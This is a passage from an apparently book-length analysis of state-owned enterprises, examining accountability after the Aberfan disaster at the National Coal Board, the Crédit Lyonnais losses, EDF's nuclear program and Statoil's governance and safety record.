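Nationalization explains only part of the improvement, because the rate had already dropped by more than a quarter in the eight years before it, though the government directed the privately owned mines for some of that time, during the war. Machinery also changed the work. In 1947 miners still loaded nearly all the coal by hand, but by 1966 machines loaded most of it, so fewer men worked at the coalface for each ton. Hydraulic supports held up the roof more reliably than wooden props, and falling roofs had long killed more miners than the famous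 explosions. Public ownership probably sped up these changes, because the Board could pay for equipment that many small companies could not have afforded. The Board also closed many old pits.

Parliament set up the Mines Inspectorate in the nineteenth century to police private mine owners. After nationalization it was independent of the Board and kept its power to prosecute, which was clearly better than the Soviet arrangement for nuclear power. But the inspectors worked for the Ministry of Power, which also sponsored the Board and looked after its interests in government. They knew a great deal about roofs, gas and explosives underground, but much less about what the Board did with its waste.

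### The tip above the school

Coal mines bring up rock along with the coal. The narrow valleys of South Wales had little flat land, so companies piled the rock on the mountainsides in heaps called tips. Loosely dumped waste can stay in place on a slope while it is fairly dry. When water fills the gaps between the particles, they can stop holding together, and the heap may suddenly flow downhill like a liquid.

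At 9:15 on the morning of October 21, 1966, Tip 7, a waste heap at the Merthyr Vale colliery, collapsed above the village of Aberfan. The Oxford political scientist Iain McLean, in *Aberfan*, puts the slide at about 100,000 tons. It crushed a farm, then buried Pantglas Junior School and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. The National Coal Board had started Tip 7 in 1958 on top of springs that appeared on the Ordnance Survey map and that village boys had played in.

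The industry had known about the danger for decades. In December 1939 a tip at Abercynon, a few miles to the south, slid about 1,430 feet and blocked a road and a river. According to the Welsh Office's *A Selection of Technical Reports Submitted to The Aberfan Tribunal* (1969), the slide could have caused a disaster like Aberfan if anyone had lived in its path. That month, someone at Powell Duffryn wrote a report called "The sliding of colliery rubbish tips". Powell Duffryn's managing director at the time was Hyndley, who later became the Coal Board's first chairman, yet the Board never adopted a policy on tips. In 1944, Tip 4 at Aberfan slid to within 550 feet of a disused canal just above the school.

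In 1963 the local council's deputy engineer wrote to the Board under the heading "Danger from coal slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". That autumn part of Tip 7 slipped, and the Board's workers tipped more waste into the hole. In 1964 a councillor, Mrs. Williams, warned a planning meeting that if the tip moved it could threaten the whole school. After another tip failed at Tymawr in 1965, a Board official asked for inspections in an internal memorandum. McLean found that the two area engineers who might have carried one out at Aberfan were feuding, and that neither had inspected the tip, although one claimed to have.

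The principal-agent problem took an unusual form at Aberfan, where the public knew more than the Board's headquarters, with local managers in between. Those managers told the council that experts were checking the tips, and the council had no experts of its own to challenge them. Alderman Tudor, who had also raised the matter with the Board, told the inquiry that as a layman he could not argue with the Board's man, "because he could have blinded me". Richard Marsh, the Minister of Power, admitted to the Commons that the warnings never got beyond the local area.

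Some people also suspected that villagers and managers kept quiet because they feared the pit would close if it had nowhere else to dump its waste. The inquiry examined this but found too little evidence to support it.

No British law required anyone to keep a tip stable, keep plans of it or report that it had moved. The Mines and Quarries Act of 1954 had left tips out, and the law in almost every other country had the same gap. Inspectors drove past the Aberfan tips for years without noticing the bulges and the water coming out at the bottom. McLean attributes this partly to their careers. Most had worked their way up in the mines, where the dangerous, skilled and respected work was underground, and like the managers, they paid little attention to the surface.

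### The truth in ten months

Prime Minister Harold Wilson reached Aberfan on the day of the disaster and ordered an inquiry led by a judge, Edmund Davies. Robens first went to be installed as chancellor of the University of Surrey. When he arrived in Aberfan, he told a television reporter that it had been "impossible to know" about the spring beneath the tip, which astonished people who had known about it all their lives.

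The tribunal sat for 76 days and heard 136 witnesses. The Board blamed an unusual combination of geological features and did not abandon that position until day 65, when its own witnesses conceded under questioning that engineers could have foreseen the danger. Robens then testified that the Board had accepted this before the hearings began. *The Aberfan tragedy* (Petley, 2016) recounts that his evidence was so contradictory that the Board's own lawyer asked the tribunal to ignore it. The government had agreed to pay for the bereaved families' lawyers, and McLean credits their barrister, Desmond Ackner, with forcing the admission of liability.

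In August 1967 the tribunal published its report, a "terrifying tale of bungling ineptitude". Single Aspect's *Aberfan remembered* (2016) reproduces its first finding, that "blame for the disaster rests upon the National Coal Board". The report named nine people as partly responsible and identified the lack of any policy on tips as the basic cause. Although the government that commissioned the inquiry also owned the Board, the British public had an honest official account within ten months, while Soviet citizens waited years for one of Chernobyl.

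### No dismissals, and a bill for the victims

Nobody lost a job or faced charges over Aberfan. The Board reassigned the employees whom the tribunal had criticized and who still worked there. Marsh had meanwhile promoted W. V. Sheppard, the Board's director of production, to full Board member, within weeks of Sheppard admitting in evidence how little he knew about tips. When an MP asked whether he would have promoted Sheppard after reading the tribunal's report, Marsh called the question hypothetical.

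Robens, the Board's chairman, offered to resign, but Marsh, the minister, refused to let him. Marsh said that removing Robens would have delayed urgent work on the tips, that the miners supported him, and that a chairman was only "first among equals" on a board that shared responsibility. To be consistent, he said, he would have had to consider dismissing the entire Board. Neither man therefore answered for the Board, since the minister did not run it and the chairman was only one of its members.

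The government's papers, which became public in 1997, showed how Robens had managed this. He had obtained the tribunal's report ten days early and organized support among branches of the miners' union. According to McLean, he then dictated the wording of his resignation letter and of the minister's reply, and made Marsh remove a sentence pointing out that the whole Board was vulnerable. Johnes and McLean write in *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster* that ministers gave in because the government was closing pits rapidly and they thought only Robens could do it without provoking a national strike. The voters of Aberfan had no such leverage, since Labour was certain to win their seat.

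The Board first offered each bereaved family £50 and eventually paid £500, which its lawyers considered generous. The public gave the village £1.75 million through a disaster fund. The villagers wanted the remaining tips removed, but the Board refused to pay, insisting that the tips were safe even though they violated its own safety criteria. A private contractor offered to clear them for a fifth of the Board's estimate if he could sell the coal they contained. Civil servants advised Marsh to reject the offer, partly because the contractor would have undercut the Board's price.

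The Ministry of Power also opposed making the Board pay, arguing that the Board was already losing money and would only lose more. This was an example of a soft budget constraint. In 1968 the government instead pressed the disaster fund's trustees into contributing £150,000. The Charity Commission, which was supposed to protect such funds, did not object. It had also advised the trustees to check whether parents had been "close" to their dead children before giving them money.

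In 1997 a new Labour government repaid the £150,000 without interest. McLean estimated that £1.5 million would have been closer to the true value. In 2007 the Welsh government announced another £2 million for charities in Aberfan.

The tribunal influenced the law more than it influenced careers. In 1969 Parliament passed the Mines and Quarries (Tips) Act, which the Law Commission's *Regulating Coal Tip Safety in Wales* describes as the first British legislation on the stability of mining waste. The Act put tips at working mines under the inspectors and gave councils powers over abandoned ones. Petley, a landslide researcher, sees the absence of another Aberfan as a sign that the reforms worked, though most of the pits that produced the waste have also closed.

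### Would a private owner have answered for it?

Private owners had no better record with tips. The slides of 1939 and 1944 both happened under private ownership, and the tribunal noted that the Board was "following in the footsteps of their predecessors". S. O. Davies remembered that, as a young miner, he asked a colliery manager why the company did not pack its waste back underground, and the manager told him in confidence that tipping it on the hillside was cheaper. Still, one could expect more of the Board, because a national monopoly with its own engineers could have learned from one slide and inspected every tip in the country, while hundreds of competing companies might each have had to learn from their own accidents.

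The courts did not punish private owners much either. In 1934 an explosion at the privately owned Gresford colliery killed 266 men, and the only convictions that followed were for poor record-keeping. To convict a company of manslaughter, prosecutors had to prove that at least one individual had a guilty mind, according to a University of Oxford account of McLean's research. That is hard to prove in a large organization where everyone has neglected the same thing. The prosecution of the ferry company P&O over the 1987 capsizing at Zeebrugge failed on this point. Parliament did not make such convictions easier until 2007. Aberfan's parents would not have received more from a private company either, because £500 was in line with what courts and insurers then paid for the death of a child.

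State ownership probably did the most harm after the disaster. Margaret Thatcher, then the Conservatives' spokesman on power, told the Commons that it was "a jolly sight easier" to control private industry than the Coal Board, "which we own". If Powell Duffryn, a private company, had still owned the tips, ministers would not have appointed its chairman, its losses would not have fallen on the Treasury, and civil servants would have had less reason to protect its prices from a contractor. A large private employer can also frighten a government, especially when thousands of jobs depend on it, but ministers would have found it much harder to ask a charity for bereaved families to pay a private company's bill.

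## Crédit Lyonnais and France's civil-service elite

The ministers who dealt with Britain's Coal Board were politicians, and many of its managers came from the coal industry. In France, a state-owned company's chairman, its regulator and the official who represented the state as owner had often attended the same school and worked in the same ministry. Crédit Lyonnais became the most expensive example of what such closeness can lead to.

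Henri Germain founded Crédit Lyonnais in Lyon in 1863, and by the early twentieth century it was the largest bank in the world. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government nationalized it in December 1945, along with the Bank of France and three other big deposit banks, to direct credit toward rebuilding the country. Two months earlier, the same government had founded the École nationale d'administration (ENA), a school for senior civil servants.

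### From the school to the bank

ENA's top graduates could choose to join the finance inspectorate, a small corps of officials who audit public bodies. After a few years, an inspector typically moved to the Treasury, the finance ministry department that managed the state's shareholdings, or to a minister's personal staff, known as a *cabinet*. Inspectors often went on to chair a bank or state company, a move the French call *pantouflage*.

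Three chairmen of Crédit Lyonnais were finance inspectors who had directed the Treasury: François Bloch-Lainé (1967–1974), Claude Pierre-Brossolette (1976–1982) and Jean-Yves Haberer, whom the government appointed in 1988. Jean Deflassieux, the Socialists' choice in 1982, had instead made his career inside the bank.

Haberer had directed the Treasury from 1978 to 1982. Jacques de Larosière, the governor of the Bank of France, had held the job just before him, and Jean-Claude Trichet held it from 1987 to 1993. All three were finance inspectors. As governor, de Larosière chaired the Banking Commission, which regulated the banks, and the Treasury had a seat on it. The manager of Crédit Lyonnais, the owner's representative and the regulator therefore all came from the same professional circle.

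In *l'action de l'Etat dans les plans de redressement du Crédit Lyonnais*, a report for the Senate's finance committee, Senator Alain Lambert (1995) asked how far officials can go in supervising a company run by their former superior. The full cabinet usually appointed chairmen by decree, and only another such decree could remove them, which almost never happened. A Treasury official with doubts about Haberer, a former head of the Treasury, would have had to persuade the whole cabinet to remove him.

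The board was no obstacle either. France's Court of Auditors, the Cour des comptes, read its minutes and found that members generally did not debate. Lambert notes that the employees' representatives asked most of the few questions, and that their questions were often good.

### Haberer's expansion

Haberer believed that the government wanted Crédit Lyonnais to behave like a German bank and buy large, supportive stakes in French industry, according to The Independent's *View from City Road*, which describes the findings of a 1994 parliamentary inquiry. He spent billions of francs this way without building the management systems to control the spending. The expansion made Crédit Lyonnais the biggest bank in Europe, but it may have started before him. The deputy Dominique Baert dates it from 1986 in *commission d'enquête sur la gestion du consortium de réalisation (CDR)*, a report to the National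 Assembly's finance committee (Baert 2000).

Much of the money went into property. Office prices in the Paris region rose 60 percent between 1986 and 1990, then fell almost to their 1986 level by 1993, according to the Cour des comptes' *L'intervention de l'État dans la crise du secteur financier* (2000). State-linked banks often lent to developers who had put in no money of their own. A developer who borrowed 100 million francs to build an office block would keep 20 million, less interest, if it sold for 120 million, but if it sold for 70 million, the bank would lose 30 million and the developer would lose nothing. At many of these banks, one person could approve a loan without a committee checking it, and the banks kept financing new projects after the crisis was obvious.

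Crédit Lyonnais also had subsidiaries that its headquarters barely controlled. Its Dutch subsidiary lent heavily to Giancarlo Parretti, an Italian businessman who bought the Hollywood studio Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM). The inquiry put the bank's exposure to the businesses of Parretti and his associate Florio Fiorini at about $2 billion, plus $2.5 billion lent to MGM, which the bank had to take over (American Banker's *Study of Credit Lyonnais rips ex-president*). Another subsidiary lent more than 500 million francs to Bernard Tapie, a businessman and Socialist deputy.

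State ownership does not fully explain these losses. At the end of 1992, Crédit Lyonnais's doubtful property loans not yet covered by reserves equaled 21 percent of its capital. The figure was below 10 percent at BNP, another large state-owned bank, and at the private banks Société Générale and Paribas. Some private banks failed in the same slump.

In the early 1990s the regulator, the Banking Commission, made the trouble harder to see by encouraging banks, public and private, to recognize their losses gradually, so as not to "add crisis to crisis". It took a firmer line from April 1992. That year the Court of Auditors also warned the government about the public banks' property lending, but most of the bad loans had already been made.

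### Rescue by installments

Crédit Lyonnais reported losses of 21 billion francs between 1992 and 1994, according to The Irish Times' *Inquiry into Credit Lyonnais*. The public eventually paid several times as much, because the rescues moved bad assets out of the bank before it had recorded all the losses on them.

In the first rescue, in early 1994, the bank's main public shareholders put in nearly 5 billion francs, and a separate company took over 43 billion francs of doubtful property assets. But that November, the director of the Treasury told the finance minister that the bank was virtually bankrupt.

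The second rescue, in April 1995, was much larger. Crédit Lyonnais was to sell assets with a net book value of about 135 billion francs to a new company, the Consortium de Réalisation (CDR), although officials expected the assets to lose about 50 billion. CDR paid the full book value with money from a state body, which had borrowed it from Crédit Lyonnais. The bank thus exchanged doubtful assets for a safe claim on the state, and the government did not have to find the money at once.

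To cover most of the loss, the state body was to invest about 10 billion francs in a bond that paid nothing until 2014. At the April 1995 interest rate of 7.8 percent, the investment would grow to about 45 billion, enough to repay the 10 billion and absorb 35 billion of losses. When the Senate examined the plan that autumn, the rate had fallen to 7.25 percent and the expected sum to 38 billion. Lambert acknowledged that Parliament could do little except ratify what the government had already agreed.

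The bank needed almost 4 billion francs of emergency aid in 1996, and the government privatized it in 1999. The Cour des comptes estimated that all the bank rescues of the decade, including those of three smaller institutions, had cost more than 130 billion francs (about 20 billion euros) in 1999 values. Later estimates commonly put Crédit Lyonnais's share at about 15 billion euros.

Letting the bank fail might have cost the state as much, since Lambert reports an estimate of at least 100 billion francs. But the expectation of a rescue, known as a soft budget constraint, had helped create the problem. Outside analysts assumed that a state company would survive whatever its accounts showed, and Lambert suspected that its auditors felt free to omit reservations they would have published about a private company.

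The cleanup also benefited lawyers, auditors and other advisers, on whom CDR spent about 2.4 billion francs between 1996 and 1999. Politicians intervened too. While CDR was supposed to be selling its assets, the chairman of AOM, an airline it owned, pursued a merger with a failing competitor, apparently with the government's support. But CDR did not sell everything cheaply. It turned down 1 billion francs for a stake in Artémis, the billionaire François Pinault's holding company, and the stake later sold for 4.1 billion.

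### Who paid for the failure

The government replaced Haberer in November 1993 and gave him another state-controlled lender to run, then removed him from that post within months. His successor at Crédit Lyonnais, Jean Peyrelevade, replaced other senior managers. Though chosen as a reformer, Peyrelevade was himself close to official circles, having once advised a Socialist prime minister.

Haberer asked for a parliamentary inquiry, and President Mitterrand backed him. In July 1994 the inquiry condemned his acquisitions, his "monarchical" style and his weak control of risk. It also suggested that some of the bank's officials might have been corrupt, but according to The Independent it found nothing against Haberer's honor. Many people suspected that the Socialists had used the bank to help their friends, while Peyrelevade blamed bad management. The journalist Nicholas Faith, in *The banker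 of last resort* (Faith 1994), saw Haberer as the product of a flawed system. This is more convincing than blaming one man, because the system had appointed him, failed to question him and then found him another job.

Courts took much longer. By 2000 the auditors had referred six cases from the various bank rescues to prosecutors, and all six were still open. A special court for public managers had imposed one fine, of 1 million francs, which was under appeal. In 1995 Parliament made managers of state companies liable to fines of up to a year's salary for serious mismanagement, but the law did not apply to earlier conduct. In June 2003, almost ten years after Haberer's dismissal, a Paris court gave him an 18-month suspended sentence over the bank's misleading accounts. It acquitted Trichet, who became president of the European Central Bank that November.

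### Former officials in French boardrooms

One disastrous bank could be bad luck, so economists have looked for the same pattern across French business. In *Social networks in the boardroom*, Kramarz and Thesmar used data on the executives and outside directors of listed French companies to show that chief executives tended to have directors from their own networks, and that networks of former senior civil servants had the most influence on who sat on boards. Their earlier working paper, on companies listed in Paris between 1992 and 2003, found that chief executives who had been civil servants were less likely than others to lose their jobs when their companies did badly.

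*The Cost of Political Connections* (Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues, 2018) examined whether these connections affected what companies did, using data on individual plants from 1987 to 2002. Former civil servants were 11 percent of the chief executives in the sample but controlled more than 60 percent of the assets of listed companies. The researchers counted chief executives as politically connected if they had served in a minister's cabinet, and compared hiring at connected and unconnected companies in local election years.

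In those years, connected companies added more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer. The differences were largest in cities with close elections, where a few hundred jobs could help a mayor most. The companies appeared to get neither larger subsidies nor lower local taxes in return. Their return on assets was 1–2 percent lower than that of unconnected companies, according to the Review of Finance's summary of the study.

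To test whether weaker companies simply attracted former officials, the researchers looked at companies that changed their chief executive. When a connected executive replaced an unconnected one, the return on assets was 2.2 percent lower than when one unconnected executive replaced another. This makes that explanation less likely, though companies may still choose a connected executive when they expect trouble. The favors also crossed party lines, so ideology does not explain them well. Schoar (2018), a coauthor, suspects that the executives were spending company money to raise their own standing among the elite.

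The hiring pattern held after the researchers controlled for past state ownership. Privatizing a company therefore does not necessarily break up the network that runs it. Private owners can be just as helpful to politicians. In *Private Credit under Political Influence*, Delatte, Matray and Pinardon-Touati studied French lending from 2007 to 2017 and found that private banks increased credit to local companies by 9–14 percent in years when a powerful incumbent faced a contested election. In this case the banks did get something in return, as those that lent more also won more business from local public bodies.

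### The same elite, running reactors

Électricité de France (EDF), which the state nationalized in 1946, also drew its leaders from France's elite schools, though more of them were engineers. Some came from the same political circles as the bankers. Edmond Alphandéry, the finance minister who presented the Crédit Lyonnais rescue in March 1995, became EDF's chairman later that year. Yet EDF built one of the world's largest nuclear fleets and mostly ran it well.

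In 1969 the government abandoned the gas-cooled reactors that France's atomic energy commission had developed and turned to the American pressurized-water design that EDF preferred. After the oil shock of 1973, it ordered dozens. By the early 2000s EDF had 58 of these reactors, which supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity. They all descended from one Westinghouse design, and EDF ordered them in series of near-identical units, so builders could apply what they learned on one reactor to the next, and engineers who found a fault in one knew where to look in the others.

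EDF was also both the architect and the operator of its power stations, so its staff knew their plants' design far better than the operators at Chernobyl knew theirs. In 1980 fuel melted in one of EDF's older gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent, on the Loire, but France has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

EDF probably did better than Crédit Lyonnais partly because of the kind of work it did. A bank can report a profit on a bad loan for years, especially if its regulator lets it recognize losses slowly, but a power station that stops producing electricity is much harder to hide. EDF was also copying a proven design, and it did worse when it tried something new. It began building a larger reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and promised it for 2012, but it did not reach full power until 2025.

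Standardization also means that a shared flaw can disable many reactors at once. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in the pipes of a reactor at Civaux, in western France. It shut down other reactors to inspect them during a European energy crisis, and its nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than 30 years. EDF lost almost 18 billion euros that year. The shutdowns are good evidence that someone in the French system could put safety ahead of production, even when production was worth a great deal to the government.

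An independent regulator cannot explain the early success of France's nuclear fleet, because most of the fleet was built while safety inspectors still worked for ministries. A law of June 13, 2006 created an independent regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). Its five commissioners served fixed terms, and the government could not dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. ASN took technical advice from a separate public institute, the IRSN.

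In 2024 Parliament merged ASN and the institute, and the new authority, ASNR, began work on January 1, 2025. ASN welcomed the merger and described the result as more independent and robust. Many of the institute's staff had opposed it because they feared that experts who worked for the decision-maker would find it harder to publish unwelcome advice.

ASNR can still impose conditions and penalties on EDF. In 2025 it allowed EDF's 20 reactors of 1,300 megawatts to run beyond 40 years, subject to improvements at each one. EDF must also report publicly every year on its progress and on whether it and its contractors have the capacity to finish the work, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years*. The government, which has owned all of EDF since 2023, still decides whether to license a new plant, with advice from ASNR.

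## Norway's Statoil, now Equinor

Norway divided the powers over its oil industry almost at the start, whereas France gave its nuclear industry an independent regulator decades after building most of its reactors. In 1972, less than three years after its first big oil discovery, Norway had a ministry to set policy, a directorate to handle technical regulation and a state company, Statoil, to run the business. This "Norwegian model" is the best-known working example of separation of functions. But within ten years Statoil had outgrown it, and Parliament had to intervene.

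### Three bodies for one industry

The American company Phillips found the giant Ekofisk field in the Norwegian North Sea in late 1969. The center-right government wanted Norsk Hydro, a large industrial company, to lead Norway's part in the new industry, and from October 1970 the state secretly bought shares to raise its stake in Hydro above half. Finn Lied and his deputy Arve Johnsen, the Labour politicians who took over the Ministry of Industry in March 1971, preferred to start a new company. Ryggvik (2015) explains in *A Short History of the Norwegian Oil Industry* that they thought Hydro would be too hard to direct, because a new owner would not change the loyalties and habits of the people inside it. On June 14, 1972, Parliament agreed to create Statoil as a wholly state-owned company, and Johnsen became its first chief executive.

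The ministry advised the government on which areas to open and which companies to admit. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate collected geological data, examined the companies' plans for each field and oversaw safety. Statoil looked for oil and sold it under the same technical rules as Mobil or Esso.

The government usually licenses an oil field to a group of companies. Each company pays a fixed percentage of the costs, takes the same percentage of the oil and votes on the group's decisions. One member, the operator, runs the work. In the 1970s, the government routinely gave Statoil at least half of each new licence.

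People at the top moved between these bodies more easily than the design implied, much as they did in France. Johnsen was at the ministry when Esso and Shell applied for some promising blocks beside Britain's Brent field, and he saw their application. When they tried again in early 1973, he was running Statoil. He knew from the earlier application what the blocks might be worth, and he asked for all of them. Even Lied thought this went too far, but Statoil got 50 percent of what turned out to be Statfjord, one of the largest oil fields in the world. Lied became Statoil's chairman in 1974 and stayed for ten years.

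### A state within the state

Statoil used its votes to build up Norwegian industry and its own position. In 1977, Johnsen and his allies set up an engineering company, Norwegian Petroleum Consultants, and more or less forced the country's two biggest construction firms to give it some of their engineers. The new company then won a large contract at Statfjord, where Statoil held half the votes. Thurber and Istad, in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, credit Statoil with technical breakthroughs in these years, which they attribute partly to the freedom of a company that faced "few consequences for failure". That freedom also helps to explain Statoil's cost overruns.

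By 1980–81, forecasts suggested that Statoil might control a third of government revenue by 2000, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Mellbye commission* (2019). The Conservatives warned of a "state within the state" and made the company's power the main issue in their oil policy. They found allies in the ministry, where, according to Krogh's *Curbing the cash flow*, civil servants resented Statoil for getting politicians to approve its projects before the ministry's assessments had carried any weight. These officials formally supervised the company, but in practice its chief executive could bypass them.

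The Conservatives took office in 1981 and in February 1982 appointed a commission under a Supreme Court judge, Jens Christian Mellbye. Labour called it a "commissioned work", somewhat fairly, because its terms of reference closely followed the Conservatives' program. After a year the commission unanimously recommended sending much of Statoil's revenue straight to the Treasury, ending the company's veto in the licence groups, and strengthening the ministry and the directorate. It wanted the changes to cover existing licences, because otherwise they would have had little effect for many years. Sources inside Statoil told a newspaper that the proposals amounted to an amputation.

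The government proposed dividing Statoil's share of each licence in two. Statoil would keep one part, and the state would own the other directly, paying its share of the costs and collecting its share of the income. The state's part is known as the state's direct financial interest, or SDFI. The government did not propose closer political supervision of Statoil, because it wanted to keep politics out of the company's commercial decisions.

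The proposal for the Gullfaks field shows how large the change was. Statoil held 85 percent of the licence by Krogh's account (Ryggvik puts its initial share at 91 percent), and the government proposed to take over 73 of those 85 points. Suppose the field earns 10 billion kroner in a year and costs 4 billion to run. Before tax, the remaining 6 billion would be divided as follows:

| Owner | Share before | Cash before | Share after | Cash after |
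|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statoil | 85% | 5.10 billion | 12% | 0.72 billion |
| The state, directly | 0% | 0 | 73% | 4.38 billion |
| Other companies | 15% | 0.90 billion | 15% | 0.90 billion |

Because the state owned all of Statoil, it was no richer on paper. But Parliament, rather than Statoil's board, would now decide how to spend the 4.38 billion. New voting rules also required Statoil to get at least one partner's support to pass a decision, whereas before it could outvote them all.

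Labour opposed the plan for three years. Then, on March 12, 1984, it offered to negotiate, and party leaders reached a deal in four meetings over two weeks. Labour accepted the principle, and in return Statoil kept its whole share of Statfjord. Parliament approved the settlement that June. Krogh calls the vote unanimous, but Meland, in *Clipping Statoil's wings and the Statfjord effect*, records that the far-right Progress Party voted against it.

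The exception for Statfjord proved expensive for the state. Statfjord was already producing cheaply, while many of the fields in which the state took a direct share still needed heavy investment. In a year when Gullfaks cost 5 billion kroner to develop and earned nothing, the state would pay 3.65 billion and Statoil only 0.6 billion. After the oil price collapsed in 1986, the Treasury's net cash flow from petroleum fell almost to zero by 1988, while Statoil kept earning income from Statfjord.

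In the end the reform worked, and later governments of both left and right kept it. The separate bodies in the 1972 design had not restrained Statoil on their own. Restraining the company also took an opposition party that could win votes by attacking it, and civil servants who knew enough about oil to help that party.

### Mongstad

Johnsen wanted Statoil to refine and sell oil as well as produce it, like the big international companies. In 1984, Parliament approved an expansion of the refinery at Mongstad, north of Bergen, estimated to cost just over 4 billion kroner in 1983 prices. Norsk Hydro, which owned 30 percent of the refinery, withdrew and left Statoil to carry the risk alone.

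The estimates then rose faster than the board could follow them. Eide traces them through the board's minutes in *Arve Johnsen's departure*. Statoil's plan for 1987 put the refinery at 5.8 billion kroner and a new crude oil terminal at 1 billion. In June the figures were 7.6 and 1.3 billion, and by the end of September they were 9.2 and 1.4 billion. The combined cost had risen from 6.8 to 10.6 billion kroner in less than a year. By then the story was on the front pages, and reporters were asking when Johnsen had first known.

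The board admitted in its report that communication between the directors and the chief executive, Johnsen, had been inadequate, but it did not ask him to leave. In mid-November the Auditor-General sharply criticized the managers, the board, the ministry and the minister. On November 19, the deputy chairman, Vidkunn Hveding, who had been the Conservative oil minister when the government appointed the Mellbye commission, moved that Johnsen should go. Hveding lost the vote and resigned the next day with two other directors. The chairman and two more directors also resigned. The Conservative leader threatened to bring down the minority Labour government unless it dismissed either Johnsen or the oil minister, Arne Øien. Øien kept his job after Johnsen offered his resignation on November 22. Harald Norvik replaced Johnsen in January 1988.

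The most powerful man in Norwegian industry lost his job about two months after the first headlines, whereas nobody at Britain's Coal Board lost a post after 144 deaths. One reason is that Norway's parliament had approved a specific sum for Mongstad, so everyone could see how much Statoil had overspent. Another is that Norway's opposition had the votes to punish the government for protecting a friend, while Britain's Labour government had a secure majority.

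### The stock market, a bribe and a loss

Norvik and his successors wanted to compete abroad and have more distance from politicians. In June 2001 the government sold almost a fifth of Statoil on the Oslo and New York stock exchanges. It also moved management of its direct shares in the fields from Statoil to Petoro, a small new state company. Claes (2002), in *Statoil*, found that the core of the old model survived the sale because the state still had a dominant role in both regulating and producing oil. The state's holding in Statoil fell further over the next few years, but after Statoil merged with Norsk Hydro's oil business in 2007, the government built it back up to 67 percent. The company changed its name to Equinor in 2018.

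The New York listing also exposed Statoil to American law. In 2002, the company agreed to pay $15.2 million to a small consulting firm, Horton Investments, for help in Iran. The real adviser was a son of former president Rafsanjani who worked in Iran's state oil industry. Statoil had paid $5.2 million of this when the newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* broke the story in September 2003, some months after the company's internal auditors raised questions. The chairman, the chief executive (Olav Fjell) and the head of international operations resigned within weeks. Norwegian prosecutors fined the company 20 million kroner, and in 2006 it accepted American penalties of $21 million.

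Statoil's later losses in the United States were much larger but had milder consequences. From the late 2000s, the company spent heavily on American shale and offshore fields, often at high prices. In May 2020, *Dagens Næringsliv* reported how much of that money had been lost, and the oil minister, Tina Bru, demanded an explanation from the chairman. In a review that Equinor published that October, the accounting firm PwC put the company's accounting losses in the United States at $21.5 billion for 2007–2019 and criticized its emphasis on growth over profit and its weak financial controls. The losses came to about 200 billion kroner, more than fifty times the rise in Mongstad's estimates during 1987, and were still far greater after allowing for inflation.

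No executive or director lost a position over the American losses. Helge Lund, who had led the expansion, had left in 2014, and his successor, Eldar Sætre, retired on a normal schedule. The losses were less likely to cause a scandal than a bribe or a refinery because they had accumulated through separate write-downs over a dozen years, the company had large profits elsewhere, and no one had ever given Parliament an American budget to compare them with.

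### How the state votes its shares

A two-thirds majority can change a Norwegian company's charter, so the state's 67 percent stake lets it do this alone. Share buybacks do not change its control, because for every 33 shares Equinor buys back from private investors and cancels, the state gives up 67 of its own in return for payment. The company's *Annual general meeting 2026* (2026) records the latest approval of this arrangement.

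The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries holds the state's shares. The state's goal is the highest possible return over time within sustainable limits, according to an October 2022 white paper that promised "greener and more active" state ownership. The state also wants to keep a technologically advanced energy company with its headquarters in Norway, and it expects companies to have climate targets in line with the Paris Agreement. But it leaves business decisions to the board and keeps ministers and the officials who handle its shares off that board. Shareholders and employees elect a corporate assembly, which chooses the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive.

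Climate votes show how this restraint works. Klesty (2020) reported in *Equinor's Shareholders Reject Climate Proposals from Activists* that shareholders rejected every climate resolution in 2020. In 2025, Equinor's plan to lower its climate ambitions and raise oil and gas production passed with 95 percent of the vote, but 32 percent of the shareholders other than the state opposed it or abstained, according to the campaign group Equinor Out's *Strong shareholder opposition to Equinor's climate rollback at the annual general meeting* (2025).

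At the same meeting, three investors asked the board to explain how higher production fitted the state's own expectation about the Paris Agreement. One of the three complained in ACCR's *Not stewardship but abdication* (2025) that the ministry voted against even this request for information, while 19 percent of the other shareholders' votes supported it. Equinor reported that none of the seven shareholder proposals put to a vote in May 2026 had passed. One asked for the company's strategy if demand for oil and gas declines, and it won just over a fifth of the non-state vote, according to Responsible Investor's *Follow This proposal at Equinor backed by 21% of independent shareholders*. It would have failed even with the entire non-state vote, because shareholders other than the state own only a third of the company.

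These votes are weak evidence of elite capture. Most Norwegians vote for parties that want oil production to continue, and a government can cut emissions through taxes and permits that bind every producer. The vote against disclosure is harder to defend. The ministry can question the board in private meetings, as British ministers did with the Coal Board's chairman, but citizens cannot attend those meetings.

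Politicians sometimes talk as if they could give Statoil orders. In 2008, the Center Party's Ola Borten Moe said that the government could stop the company's investment in Canadian oil sands "whenever we want". Pitt (2011) recalled the remark in *New Norwegian oil minister adds to Statoil oil-sands uncertainty* when Moe became oil minister. The government left the decision to the company, which agreed to sell the oil-sands business at a loss in 2016.

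The state can be a passive shareholder because most of its oil money does not come from its shares. Every oil company in Norway, including Equinor, pays 78 percent tax on its production profits. That tax and the state's direct interest in the fields usually bring in several times as much as Equinor's dividend, and the money goes into the country's sovereign wealth fund. Norwegians would therefore have collected much of their oil wealth even if foreigners had owned all the companies.

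### Who could stop unsafe work

The 1972 design left one conflict of interest in place. The directorate was supposed to help maximize the value of the fields, but it also policed safety on the platforms. On January 1, 2004, the government moved the safety staff into a separate Petroleum Safety Authority, which answered to the labor ministry instead of the oil ministry. Norwegian law also lets workers' elected safety representatives halt work that they believe puts lives in immediate danger.

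The new authority faced a serious test within eleven months. On November 28, 2004, a crew on Statoil's Snorre A platform was pulling pipe out of an old well when gas escaped into the surrounding rock and came up through the seabed directly under the platform. A spark could have killed many of the 216 people on board. Helicopters took most of them off, while a few dozen stayed to mix heavy drilling fluid from whatever materials they had left. They brought the well under control the next morning.

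The authority's investigators found 28 breaches of the rules, in both the onshore planning and the offshore work, and concluded that luck had helped prevent a catastrophe. Prosecutors fined Statoil 80 million kroner. Private investors then owned about a quarter of the company, so roughly 20 million of the fine came from them, and the state in effect paid the rest to itself.

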